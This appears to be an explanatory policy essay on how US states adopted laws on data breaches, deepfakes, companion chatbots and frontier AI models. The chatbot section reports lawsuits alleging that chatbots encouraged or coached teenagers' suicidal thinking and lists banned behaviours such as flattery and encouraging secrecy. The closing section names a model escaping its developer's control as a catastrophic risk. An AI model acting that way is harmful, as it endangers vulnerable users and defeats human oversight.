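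A state's own level of identity theft doesn't seem to have affected whether it adopted a law. Using a form of event history analysis, Romanosky and colleagues found no significant link between a state's rate of reported identity theft and its chance of adopting one. Arizona had the highest rate but passed its law in 2006, a year after North Dakota, which had the lowest. As with drunk-driving deaths, national news could still have influenced all the legislatures at once.

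California's law was in force for a year and a half before ChoicePoint disclosed its breach, and no other state copied it in that time. The duty to disclose was therefore not enough by itself, and other states acted only after a breach with a memorable story. The law was also easy to adopt, because a legislature could take most of its text from California and leave companies to pay for the notices. We can't separate these causes with a single case, but the dates fit the view that the disclosures moved the other states more than California's example did.

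### Whether the laws reduced identity theft

Supporters expected that notices would let people close accounts or freeze their credit reports, and that companies would spend more on security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices. Romanosky and colleagues tested the combined effect with half-yearly data on identity-theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, which gave 800 observations across the fifty states. They used difference-in-differences, the method that Abouk and Adams later used on texting bans, and controlled for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, and laws on credit freezes and free credit reports.

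Romanosky and colleagues found in their published paper that adopting breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 percent on average. A draft estimated the reduction at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8 percent. Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier version, with data only to 2007, found a reduction of 2 percent.

The published abstract describes the 6.1 percent as a reduction in identity theft caused by breaches, but the complaints covered identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets and mail. Romanosky and colleagues cite 35 percent as the upper figure for the share caused by breaches. If that is right, a 6.1 percent fall overall would mean a fall of at least 17 percent in thefts due to breaches. That would be a large effect for notices that many people ignore. In one survey, 44 percent of identity-theft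 victims had ignored their breach letters, and fewer than a tenth of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach used the free credit monitoring the company offered.

The pressure on companies may also have been mild. One study found that a company's share price fell 0.6 percent on the day it disclosed a breach, and that the effect was short-lived. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, but a year later its quarterly profits were up 47 percent.

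*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used a newer method called synthetic control, which compares each state that has a law with a weighted mix of states without one. It chooses the weights so that identity-theft reports in the mix match those in the state before the law. The first laws reduced reports by 5.55 percent on average, close to the 2011 estimate, although reports rose in some states.

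Kesari's results differ on which provisions matter:

| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notice to a state regulator | Down 9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for notice | Down 9.3% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | Down 7.7% |
| Right of consumers to sue | Down 3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | Up 4.9% |

Romanosky and colleagues found that strict laws reduced identity theft no more than lenient ones did. They defined a strict law as one that required notice whenever an outsider acquired data, covered all organizations and let consumers sue. Their finding is compatible with Kesari's estimates, which suggest that a low threshold for notice is counterproductive and that a right to sue helps only a little. Kesari also mentions a 2016 analysis by Sullivan and Maniff in which some provisions reduced identity theft and others increased it.

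All of this research depends on complaints that victims chose to file, and a notice may itself prompt someone to complain. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by tracking newspaper mentions of identity theft, and their result held. Even so, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls whether the laws work "far from settled." The original laws probably had a small effect, and the versions requiring notice to a regulator probably had a larger one.

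### Why Congress never passed a general law

Stevens lists at least 18 data security bills introduced in the 2005–2006 Congress, three of which Senate committees approved. Proskauer reported that business lobbyists wanted a single national standard that would preempt the state laws. One House bill, H.R. 4127, required notice only where there was "a significant risk of identity theft." Daniel Solove objected on TeachPrivacy that companies that leaked data would apparently judge that risk themselves, and that the bill would override stronger state laws.

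Privacy groups had a good reason to prefer no federal law to a weak one, since the states were already acting. EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011) notes that the group testified against federal preemption of state laws in 2009, citing improvements that states had made. Each new state law made a federal minimum less urgent for consumers and gave businesses another reason to want state laws preempted. This is the most likely explanation for the stalemate in Congress, although little direct evidence shows why particular bills died. Congress did regulate some sectors, including health data in 2009 and critical infrastructure in 2022.

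The differences among state laws were a nuisance for companies with customers across the country. Some states required notice whenever an outsider had probably acquired the data, and others only if harm was likely. Maximum civil penalties ranged from $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas to $500,000 in Florida. Hamilton counts seventeen states with a fixed deadline for notice, most often 45 days. The laws also kept changing, with eight states amending theirs in 2015 and five more in 2016, according to Foley & Lardner's *State Data Breach Notification Statutes*.

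Those amendments also improved the laws. California's original statute did not specify what a notice had to contain or require companies to inform a regulator, and the state added both requirements in 2011. By Hamilton's count, 35 states have changed the content of their laws since passing them. Kesari recommends that any federal law set a minimum and leave states free to go further, because a national law limited to the basic requirements would add little and could stop states from trying anything better. H.R. 4127 would have stopped states from going further when most had not yet passed their first law.

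## Laws on deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI to realistically depict something that never happened. Deepfakes were the first AI hazard on which nearly every state legislated. By July 2026, 49 states had at least one deepfake law (Ryan 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). As with breach notification, most of the laws came in a rush after a long wait. The first passed in 2019, but 87 percent date from 2024 or later.

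### From the first fakes to the first laws

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes," who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces swapped onto other women's bodies. The press reported the story that December, so the end of 2017 is a reasonable recognition date. *Criminalizing Deepfakes*, a review of state legislation, starts from January 1, 2018, as the approximate date when the term became popular.

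US senators considered three bills that mentioned deepfakes in 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). One of them, by Ben Sasse of Nebraska, would have made it a crime to create or distribute malicious deepfakes, but it did not pass. The states acted first. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) analyzed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and named California, Texas and Virginia as the first states with laws, all in 2019. Virginia's law covered sexual images, Texas's covered elections, and California passed laws on both. The lag before the first law was under two years.

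For elections, even that short lag may be an overestimate. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) points out that lawmakers wrote rules before deepfakes could affect the 2020 vote. If recognition requires a widely reported American incident, the first election law came more than four years before recognition, since the best-known case dates from January 2024.

Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo found a surge of deepfake bills in 2024 and a fragmented approach, with most bills covering political or sexually explicit content. Bill counts are a poor measure of legislative speed because they vary widely between trackers. For 2025, CAID, a University of Denver group that tracks AI legislation, found 125 deepfake bills, while Ballotpedia found more than 330, including those carried over from 2024. The number of states with a deepfake law is a steadier measure.

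### Two curves

From January 2025 onward, the table uses Ballotpedia's counts. The two earlier figures for political deepfakes come from Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a list of election bills kept by a consumer advocacy group.

| Date | States with a law on sexual deepfakes | States with a law on political deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| End of 2023 | No count | 5 |
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
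| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |
| July 2026 | 48 | 33 |

Ohio and New Mexico were the only states without a law on sexual deepfakes in August 2026, according to Ballotpedia (2026). New Mexico had a law on election deepfakes, so Ohio was the only state with neither.

Two of the 33 laws on political deepfakes are no longer in effect. Massachusetts wrote its law to expire in February 2025, and a federal judge struck down Hawaii's. That leaves 31, the number NCSL counted in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). In February 2026, the Massachusetts House passed two bills to replace the expired law, but the Senate had not acted on them by late August (Curi and Deehan, *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, 2026).

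| | Sexual deepfakes | Political deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition date | Late 2017 | Late 2017, or January 2024 |
| First state law | 2019 (Virginia) | June 2019 (Texas) |
| First-law lag | Under 2 years | Under 2 years, or negative |
| Twenty-fifth state | Probably 2024 | May 2025 (Montana) |
| Half-adoption time | About 5 years | 6 years |
| Forty-fifth state | First half of 2025 | Not reached (33 by July 2026) |
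| Time to forty-five states | About 6 years | More than 7 years |

The date of the twenty-fifth law on sexual deepfakes is an estimate. Ballotpedia's figures imply that states passed only about 31 deepfake laws of any kind before 2024. Several of those dealt with elections and some states passed more than one, so probably fewer than 25 states had covered sexual deepfakes by then.

Ballotpedia's definition is also broad, since it includes laws that cover only images of child sexual abuse and laws that cover only adults. *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says only that over half of the states have made nonconsensual explicit deepfakes a crime. By July 2025, 33 states protected both children and adults, so even on that stricter test the twenty-fifth state acted within about six years.

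Both kinds of deepfake law took longer to reach half the states than bans on texting while driving did, but nearly all the extra time was at the start. No state passed its first election law in 2020, 2021 or 2022. Election laws began to spread in March 2024, and the number of states with one rose from 5 to 25 in fourteen months.

### Why the laws on sexual deepfakes spread further

Legislators had a personal reason to act on political deepfakes because they are candidates themselves, just as California's lawmakers had a personal reason to act when the payroll breach exposed their data. Even so, laws on election deepfakes are less common than laws on sexual deepfakes, which are now nearly universal.

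One difference between sexual and political deepfakes is whom they harm. In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that classmates had used AI to make nude images of them. MultiState reports similar cases at numerous high schools. A legislator can meet these girls and their parents, as legislators met the families who campaigned with MADD. A fake campaign video harms a politician, who may attract little sympathy, and voters, who may never know that it misled them.

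Another difference is that most states already had a law on intimate images to build on. New Jersey had one by 2004, most states passed theirs between 2013 and 2019, and South Carolina was the last, in 2025. Legislatures wrote these laws for real photographs, so a fake that joined a woman's face to a stranger's body could fall outside them. They often closed that gap by adding only a few words to a definition.

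States also had earlier laws on sexual images of children to build on. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to computer-generated images. The Supreme Court found parts of that law too broad in 2002, and Congress passed a narrower version in 2003. States had been passing similarly worded laws since the 1990s. Ballotpedia leaves those older laws out of its count, so some of the sexual deepfake laws it counts as new updated existing protections. The delay in the table is therefore short partly because of two decades of earlier legislation. Legislators had no comparable law to amend for election deepfakes.

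Bipartisan support helped both kinds of law, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Of the 174 deepfake laws that states passed from 2019 to July 2025, 83 had sponsors from both parties. States under full Republican control passed 80 of the total, and states under full Democratic control passed 69. Public Citizen says the election laws had bipartisan support in every state that passed one.

Free speech is probably the most important difference between laws on intimate deepfakes and laws on election deepfakes. State supreme courts in Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota had upheld laws against sharing real intimate images before most states considered laws on deepfakes. Political speech has the strongest protection under the First Amendment, and judges have struck down several of the election laws.

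### California's AB 2839 and AB 2655

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted a parody in which an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the parody, and on September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day.

AB 2839 prohibited anyone from knowingly distributing, with malice, certain fabricated audio or video about candidates or voting, starting 120 days before an election. It allowed anyone who received the content to sue, and it permitted satire only with a label. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law on October 2, fifteen days after it took effect, and permanently blocked it on August 29, 2025.

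Judge Mendez's opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) shows why laws on election deepfakes are hard to write. California's AB 2839 restricted speech based on its subject, and it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. Courts allow a law like that only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting fair elections was a compelling interest, but found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. California compared the law to the rules on defamation and fraud. Mendez rejected the comparison because AB 2839 covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, while fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an actual injury.

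He also rejected the argument that the law merely required labels. A compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke," and it would have been too large to fit on Kohls's videos, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. The state could not say whether Kohls's video broke the law, which counted as evidence that the law was too vague.

AB 2655 would have required large online platforms to block or label deceptive election content and give Californians a way to report it. On August 20, 2025, Mendez ruled against it for a different reason, holding that it was preempted by Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. He permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 – Present* records that he did not decide whether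 the law also violated the First Amendment.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The appeal seems to center on AB 2655. WLF's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026), for example, describes a brief asking the court to uphold the Section 230 ruling. California may therefore have accepted its defeat on AB 2839.

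Courts have ruled against other states' laws too. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive media" in elections, according to The Washington Times (2026). Montana, the twenty-fifth state to act, prohibited deceptive AI content in the 60 days before an election. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) describes the test case, in which a former state senator sent campaign material showing three candidates holding pride flags. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled that the law violated the First Amendment, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

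The rulings did not stop other legislatures, and twelve states have passed their first law on election deepfakes since the beginning of 2025. The rulings may have influenced the content of those laws. Of the 31 states in NCSL's count, 28 require a disclosure, and only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some deepfakes outright. Maryland passed its ban in May 2026, after the California and Hawaii rulings, and it is much narrower than AB 2839. It applies only to someone who acts knowingly or recklessly and intends, for instance, to influence how someone votes, and it requires actual or intended harm to a voter, potential voter or ballot petition.

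Disclosure laws are more likely to survive court challenges, but they do less. Louisiana's law, passed in June 2026, does not cover candidates for federal office, and it lets a fabricated confession stay on the air if it carries the required warning. The Kansas Press Association cites experiments with 7,579 Americans in which labels made people less likely to believe misleading AI images. Labels that only identified an image as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share it. Compliance is hard to judge. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI. About 70 percent had no disclosure, but many of those may not have needed one.

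Laws on sexual deepfakes now face lawsuits too. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes clothed people in photographs look naked. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law and condemns such apps, thinks the ban is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. A ban on the tool gives companies more reason to sue than most earlier laws did, because those laws punished the person who made or shared an image.

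### Whether the laws followed the headlines

The rush of deepfake laws in 2024 is usually explained by three events. The school cases began to make national news in the autumn of 2023. In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote. Days later, X users viewed fake sexual images of Taylor Swift tens of millions of times.

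The dates of the election laws fit this account. The table is based on Public Citizen's list and counts only states whose legislatures held a regular session that year.

| Year | States in session without an election law | States that passed their first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| 2024 | 42 | 16 | 38% |
| 2025 | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| 2026, to mid-June | 22 | 5 | 23% |

In Gray's equation, b would have to fall from 3.6 for 2024 to 0.6 for 2025. The drop resembles those for texting bans and breach laws, and again suggests a push that reached many states at about the same time.

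But the January robocall may not have prompted the sixteen laws of 2024. They all passed in March or later, though legislatures that convene in January pass most of their bills in spring anyway. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan had already passed laws in 2023, and a companion to the bill Wisconsin passed in March 2024 dated from the previous November. A presidential election was also coming, and by then anyone could use cheap AI tools to clone a voice or fake a picture.

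The 2025 record suggests that the election mattered more than the call. Montana, Nevada and North Dakota had no regular session in 2024, and all three passed a law at their first opportunity. Of the other 26 states without a law, only four (15 percent) passed one in 2025. The share rose to 23 percent in the first half of 2026, with midterm elections approaching. The numbers are small, and the states most willing to act had already done so, but the pattern is consistent with legislators giving these bills priority in election years.

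Vetoes delayed some states too. Governors rejected bills that had passed both houses in Louisiana in 2024 and in Virginia in 2025.

Laws on sexual deepfakes did not slow down in the same way. Ballotpedia's figures imply that states passed nearly 80 deepfake laws of all kinds in 2024, compared with about 31 in the previous five years, and that timing is consistent with the Swift images having prompted the increase. But 13 of the 18 states still without a law on sexual deepfakes passed one in the first half of 2025, a year after that story had faded. The school cases better explain this steady pressure, because new ones kept occurring in different places. By March 2024, Governing's *AI Being Used to Create Porn Featuring Images of Minors* (2024) had already linked the tightening of state laws to the exploitation of children. No study seems to have tested whether states with a local school case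 acted sooner.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

At least 32 states already had a law on sexual deepfakes when President Trump signed the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The act did not penalize states that failed to pass such laws, as some federal highway laws have, so it can't explain how quickly the states acted.

The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. It also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to let people report such images. A platform must remove a reported image and any copies within 48 hours, according to an FTC notice in Hays Post (2026). Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty.

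That duty is the act's main addition to the state laws. States could punish the people who made or shared an image, but Section 230 made it difficult for them to impose duties on platforms, as California found with AB 2655. Congress can make exceptions to Section 230, which may be why it legislated on deepfakes and not on data breaches, where the states had already imposed the main duty on companies.

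The FTC enforces the removal duty, and its first steps were mild. Newsroom America reported on May 20, 2026, a day after the duty took effect, that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to complain about a platform that misses the deadline. The Justice Department also seized web domains in June that had published forged nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

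## Laws on companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is an AI program that keeps up something like a friendship or romance with its user, remembering earlier conversations and expressing apparent feelings. Twelve states passed laws on these products within sixteen months of the first such law. Legislators relied on the deaths of a few young people and their families' allegations in court, and had no injury statistics.

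### The deaths and the lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose users create chatbot characters and talk with them. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. Garcia alleged that his long, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots led to his death, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had recently rehired them.

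The suit made national news, so October 2024 is the best recognition date. March 2023 is also defensible, because a Belgian newspaper reported that month that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, but that case had no visible effect on American legislatures.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking when it should have steered him to help.

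The Character.AI cases will not establish whether a chatbot caused a death, because Character.AI and Google settled them. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* cites a court filing of January 7, 2026, in Garcia's case and reports that the defendants also settled four others. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12 and, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), is trying to sell substantially all its assets.

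The number of lawsuits against OpenAI is still growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a dozen earlier complaints by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners. California's courts have combined many of them into a single proceeding. The group filed four more on October 14, 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it had claimed its products were safe when they were not. Florida had sued in June. Only three of those nine states (Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) had a companion-chatbot law, so most of the attorneys general relied on older laws, chiefly those against deceiving consumers.

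### The first laws and the count

New York passed the first law in May 2025 as part of its state budget, a bill that had to pass. The law covers users of all ages. At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, a company must tell users they are talking to a machine. The company must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thinking and referring the user to a crisis service.

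California's SB 243 followed in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It imposes similar duties and, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), adds protections for minors, such as reminders to take breaks and the blocking of sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

The count of laws depends on which chatbots are included. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a running list from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, listed 16 chatbot laws in 15 states as of late August 2026. Five date from 2025: New York's and California's laws, a Utah law on mental-health chatbots, a Maine law that only requires disclosure, and a New Hampshire law on chatbots that endanger children. The other 11 date from 2026, when ten states passed their first chatbot law and New York passed its second.

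*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists 12 states as having companion-chatbot laws, excluding Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

### Which parties controlled the adopting states

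| Control of legislature and governorship, 2026 | States | With a companion-chatbot law |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 16 | 8 (California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington) |
| Republican | 23 | 4 (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska) |
| Divided | 11 | None |

Half of the Democratic states have passed laws on companion chatbots, compared with about a sixth of the Republican ones. Deepfake laws were more evenly spread between the parties. Republicans led some of the chatbot bills, including Georgia's and Nebraska's. Nebraska's legislature is officially nonpartisan, but Republicans hold most of the seats. Republican states have therefore been slower to act on chatbots, rather than opposed outright.

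The lack of laws in states with divided government may matter more. Ten of those states had a session in 2026, and if they had acted at the same rate as the rest, two or three would have enacted a law. Arizona's legislature passed a bill sponsored by a Republican, but Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it. Bills in Michigan and Pennsylvania cleared one chamber. With numbers this small, chance could account for the gap.

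### How fast the laws spread

| | Companion-chatbot laws |
|---|---|
| Recognition date | October 2024, or March 2023 |
| First state law | May 2025 (New York) |
| First-law lag | 7 months, or about 2 years |
| States with a law after one year | About 8 |
| States with a law after sixteen months | 12 |
| Twenty-fifth state | Not reached by December 2026 |

The one-year total of eight states includes New York, California and the six that Pluribus News' *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions* counted by mid-May 2026. One year after the first state law on election deepfakes, only two states had one, and the total did not reach twelve until 2024, almost five years after the first.

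The two histories look more alike once each wave had begun. Four legislatures had no regular session in 2026. Of the 44 states that met and did not already have a companion-chatbot law, ten (23 percent) passed one. The corresponding share was 38 percent for election deepfakes in 2024 and 45 percent for breach notification in 2005. Legislatures were therefore less likely to pass a chatbot law in the peak year than they had been to pass either of the other two in theirs. Chatbot laws spread sooner because there were no quiet years of the kind that usually follow the first statute.

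Gray's equation gives a b of about 5 for 2026, so contact between states cannot explain the jump. Bordering New York or California had no clear effect either. Two of the seven states that border one of them acted (29 percent), compared with eight of the other 37 (22 percent).

If 23 percent of the remaining states in session acted each year, the total would reach about 21 in 2027 and 27 in 2028. The half-adoption time would then be about three years, close to the figures for texting bans and breach laws. The rate may well fall, because the most eager states have already acted and 2026 was an election year. Estimates this early are also fragile, as Mallinson and Jansa showed for policies with fewer than about 20 adopters.

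### Why the laws came quickly

Children were the reported victims, and their parents became advocates. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to a US Senate committee in September 2025. Families of people killed by distracted drivers also testified, often for a decade before a law passed, so testimony from bereaved families alone does not explain how quickly chatbot laws passed. One difference is that a ban on hand-held phone use while driving exposes ordinary voters to police stops and fines, while chatbot laws impose duties on a few companies and do not require users to change their habits.

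New cases also kept arriving, as they did with deepfakes in schools, so legislators who had forgotten the Setzer case by the spring of 2026 would have heard of others. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a lawsuit by a North Carolina couple, who allege that Google's Gemini chatbot, on a school-issued Chromebook, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning her suicide. She survived.

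The basic duties are cheap and hard to oppose. All 12 laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, find that they share a single structure, with a few rules for everyone and a further set for minors. (New York and Rhode Island originally had no further set.)

Much of the text in these laws is borrowed, and the best sign of this is the three-hour reminder. New York chose that interval in 2025, and 11 of the 12 laws now use it for some or all users, although no study seems to have established that three hours is the right interval. The exception is Hawaii, which requires hourly reminders for minors. A federal bill that passed the House in 2026 also uses three hours. In Shipan and Volden's terms, this is imitation rather than learning, because New York's law had been in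 force for only about five months when Nebraska acted in April 2026, and there were no results to learn from.

Federal policy left room for state chatbot laws. President Trump threatened states that regulate AI in an executive order of December 2025, but the White House said it would not target laws that protect children, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports. Nearly every chatbot bill could be defended as such a law. Other AI bills did meet federal opposition. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) describes a February 2026 letter in which the White House told Utah legislators that their broader AI transparency bill was "unfixable."

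The promised exemption can't explain the first two laws, which came before the order. It probably mattered most in the four Republican states, all of which acted afterward. But states introduced more AI bills of every kind in 2026 than in 2025, so the order does not seem to have deterred many legislatures. Many of the chatbot laws might therefore have passed without the exemption.

### Objections and replies

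A state law that restricts what a company's chatbot can say is open to a First Amendment challenge. Courts have struck down several election-deepfake laws on that ground. By early November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok had sued to block a California law on minors' use of social media, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

Supporters can answer that requiring a company to state a plain fact about its product is much easier to defend than banning content. They can also cite one early ruling, from May 2025, in which Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss Garcia's case and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before she or a higher court could decide that question, and no court appears to have ruled on a companion-chatbot statute yet.

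The reply works less well for New York's newest law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026. It bans 12 "unsafe" features for users under 18, including flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has feelings. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked in the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A company that cannot tell where that line is may block harmless conversations to be safe.

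**Age checks.** To treat minors differently, a company has to know which users are minors, and that can mean checking everyone's age. Adults would then have to identify themselves before discussing, say, depression or sexuality. Most of the 2026 laws avoid this, according to Tobey and colleagues, because their duties toward minors apply only when the company knows or should know a user's age. Colorado and Georgia also require reasonable efforts to estimate age, though in Georgia only in proportion to the risk of sexual content. New York's new law requires age checks, but companies must offer a method that doesn't use government identification and must delete the data afterward, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. These rules reduce the privacy risk but don't eliminate it, since users must still trust the company to delete their data.

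The evidence that chatbots cause suicides is thin. More than 2,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide every year. Many teenagers use chatbots, so some of those who die will have used one, whether or not it contributed. The complaints give only one side's account, and Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent.

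This objection is a strong argument against a ban but a weak one against a referral duty. It is reasonable to ask that a company's product respond well to a crisis even if the company did not cause it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. The complaints also quote saved conversations, which are better evidence of what the chatbot told a particular child than police ever had of what a driver was doing with a phone.

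The laws may produce better data, as breach notification laws did. California's law requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals they make. Those counts will measure how often users are in distress but not whether chatbots make their distress worse.

Many legal definitions of companion chatbots fit the design of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and which was the subject of the first suits. A presentation by Washington State's technology agency, WaTech (2025), quotes a narrow definition from California's AB 1064, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. It covered only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. A general assistant that did only two of these would not have been covered, yet the later suits mostly concern general assistants such as ChatGPT and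 Gemini. Character.AI may have a new owner before nine of the 12 laws take effect.

Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska chose broader wording that covers chatbots simulating human conversation in general, with exceptions for business uses. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects to overly broad definitions and to rules that differ from state to state, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). It wants a single national approach.

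Legislatures can also correct a poor definition or a weak duty by amending the law, and the first two states to pass companion chatbot laws have amended theirs unusually quickly. California strengthened SB 243 in September 2026, eleven months after passing it. The amendment, "Adam's Law," requires companies to assess the risks to children, submit to independent child-safety audits and set default limits on how long a child can chat (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). New York added its list of banned features seventeen months after its first law. By comparison, Washington State took ten years to replace its texting ban with a law that police could enforce.

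## Laws on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws to prevent disasters that such a model might cause, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. No frontier model was known to have caused one when these states acted, whereas legislators who voted on companion chatbots could name children who had died.

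It is therefore hard to say when the hazard was recognized. The first official warnings came in autumn 2023, in an executive order by President Biden and in a declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in England. If recognition requires a disaster, legislatures passed the laws before the hazard was recognized.

| | Frontier-model laws |
|---|---|
| Recognition date | Autumn 2023, or not yet |
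| First state law | September 2025 (California) |
| First-law lag | About 2 years, or negative |
| States with a law by December 2026 | 3 |
| Twenty-fifth state | Not reached |

### SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to an analysis of the bill that followed (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), SB 1047 required developers to have a safety protocol, protection against hackers and a way to shut the model down completely before they trained it. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire an outside auditor. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered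 model. A new state board would have written regulations and audit standards.

A developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it regulated models by size without considering whether anyone used them for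 risky purposes. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom really found the bill too narrow. The law Newsom signed a year later supports that doubt, because it also leaves out small models. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties only on large companies.

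### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise him. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended making companies' safety practices public and creating a system for reporting incidents. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had known more about the dangers of their product than outsiders did. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put several of the group's recommendations into SB 53, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after his veto. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

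SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

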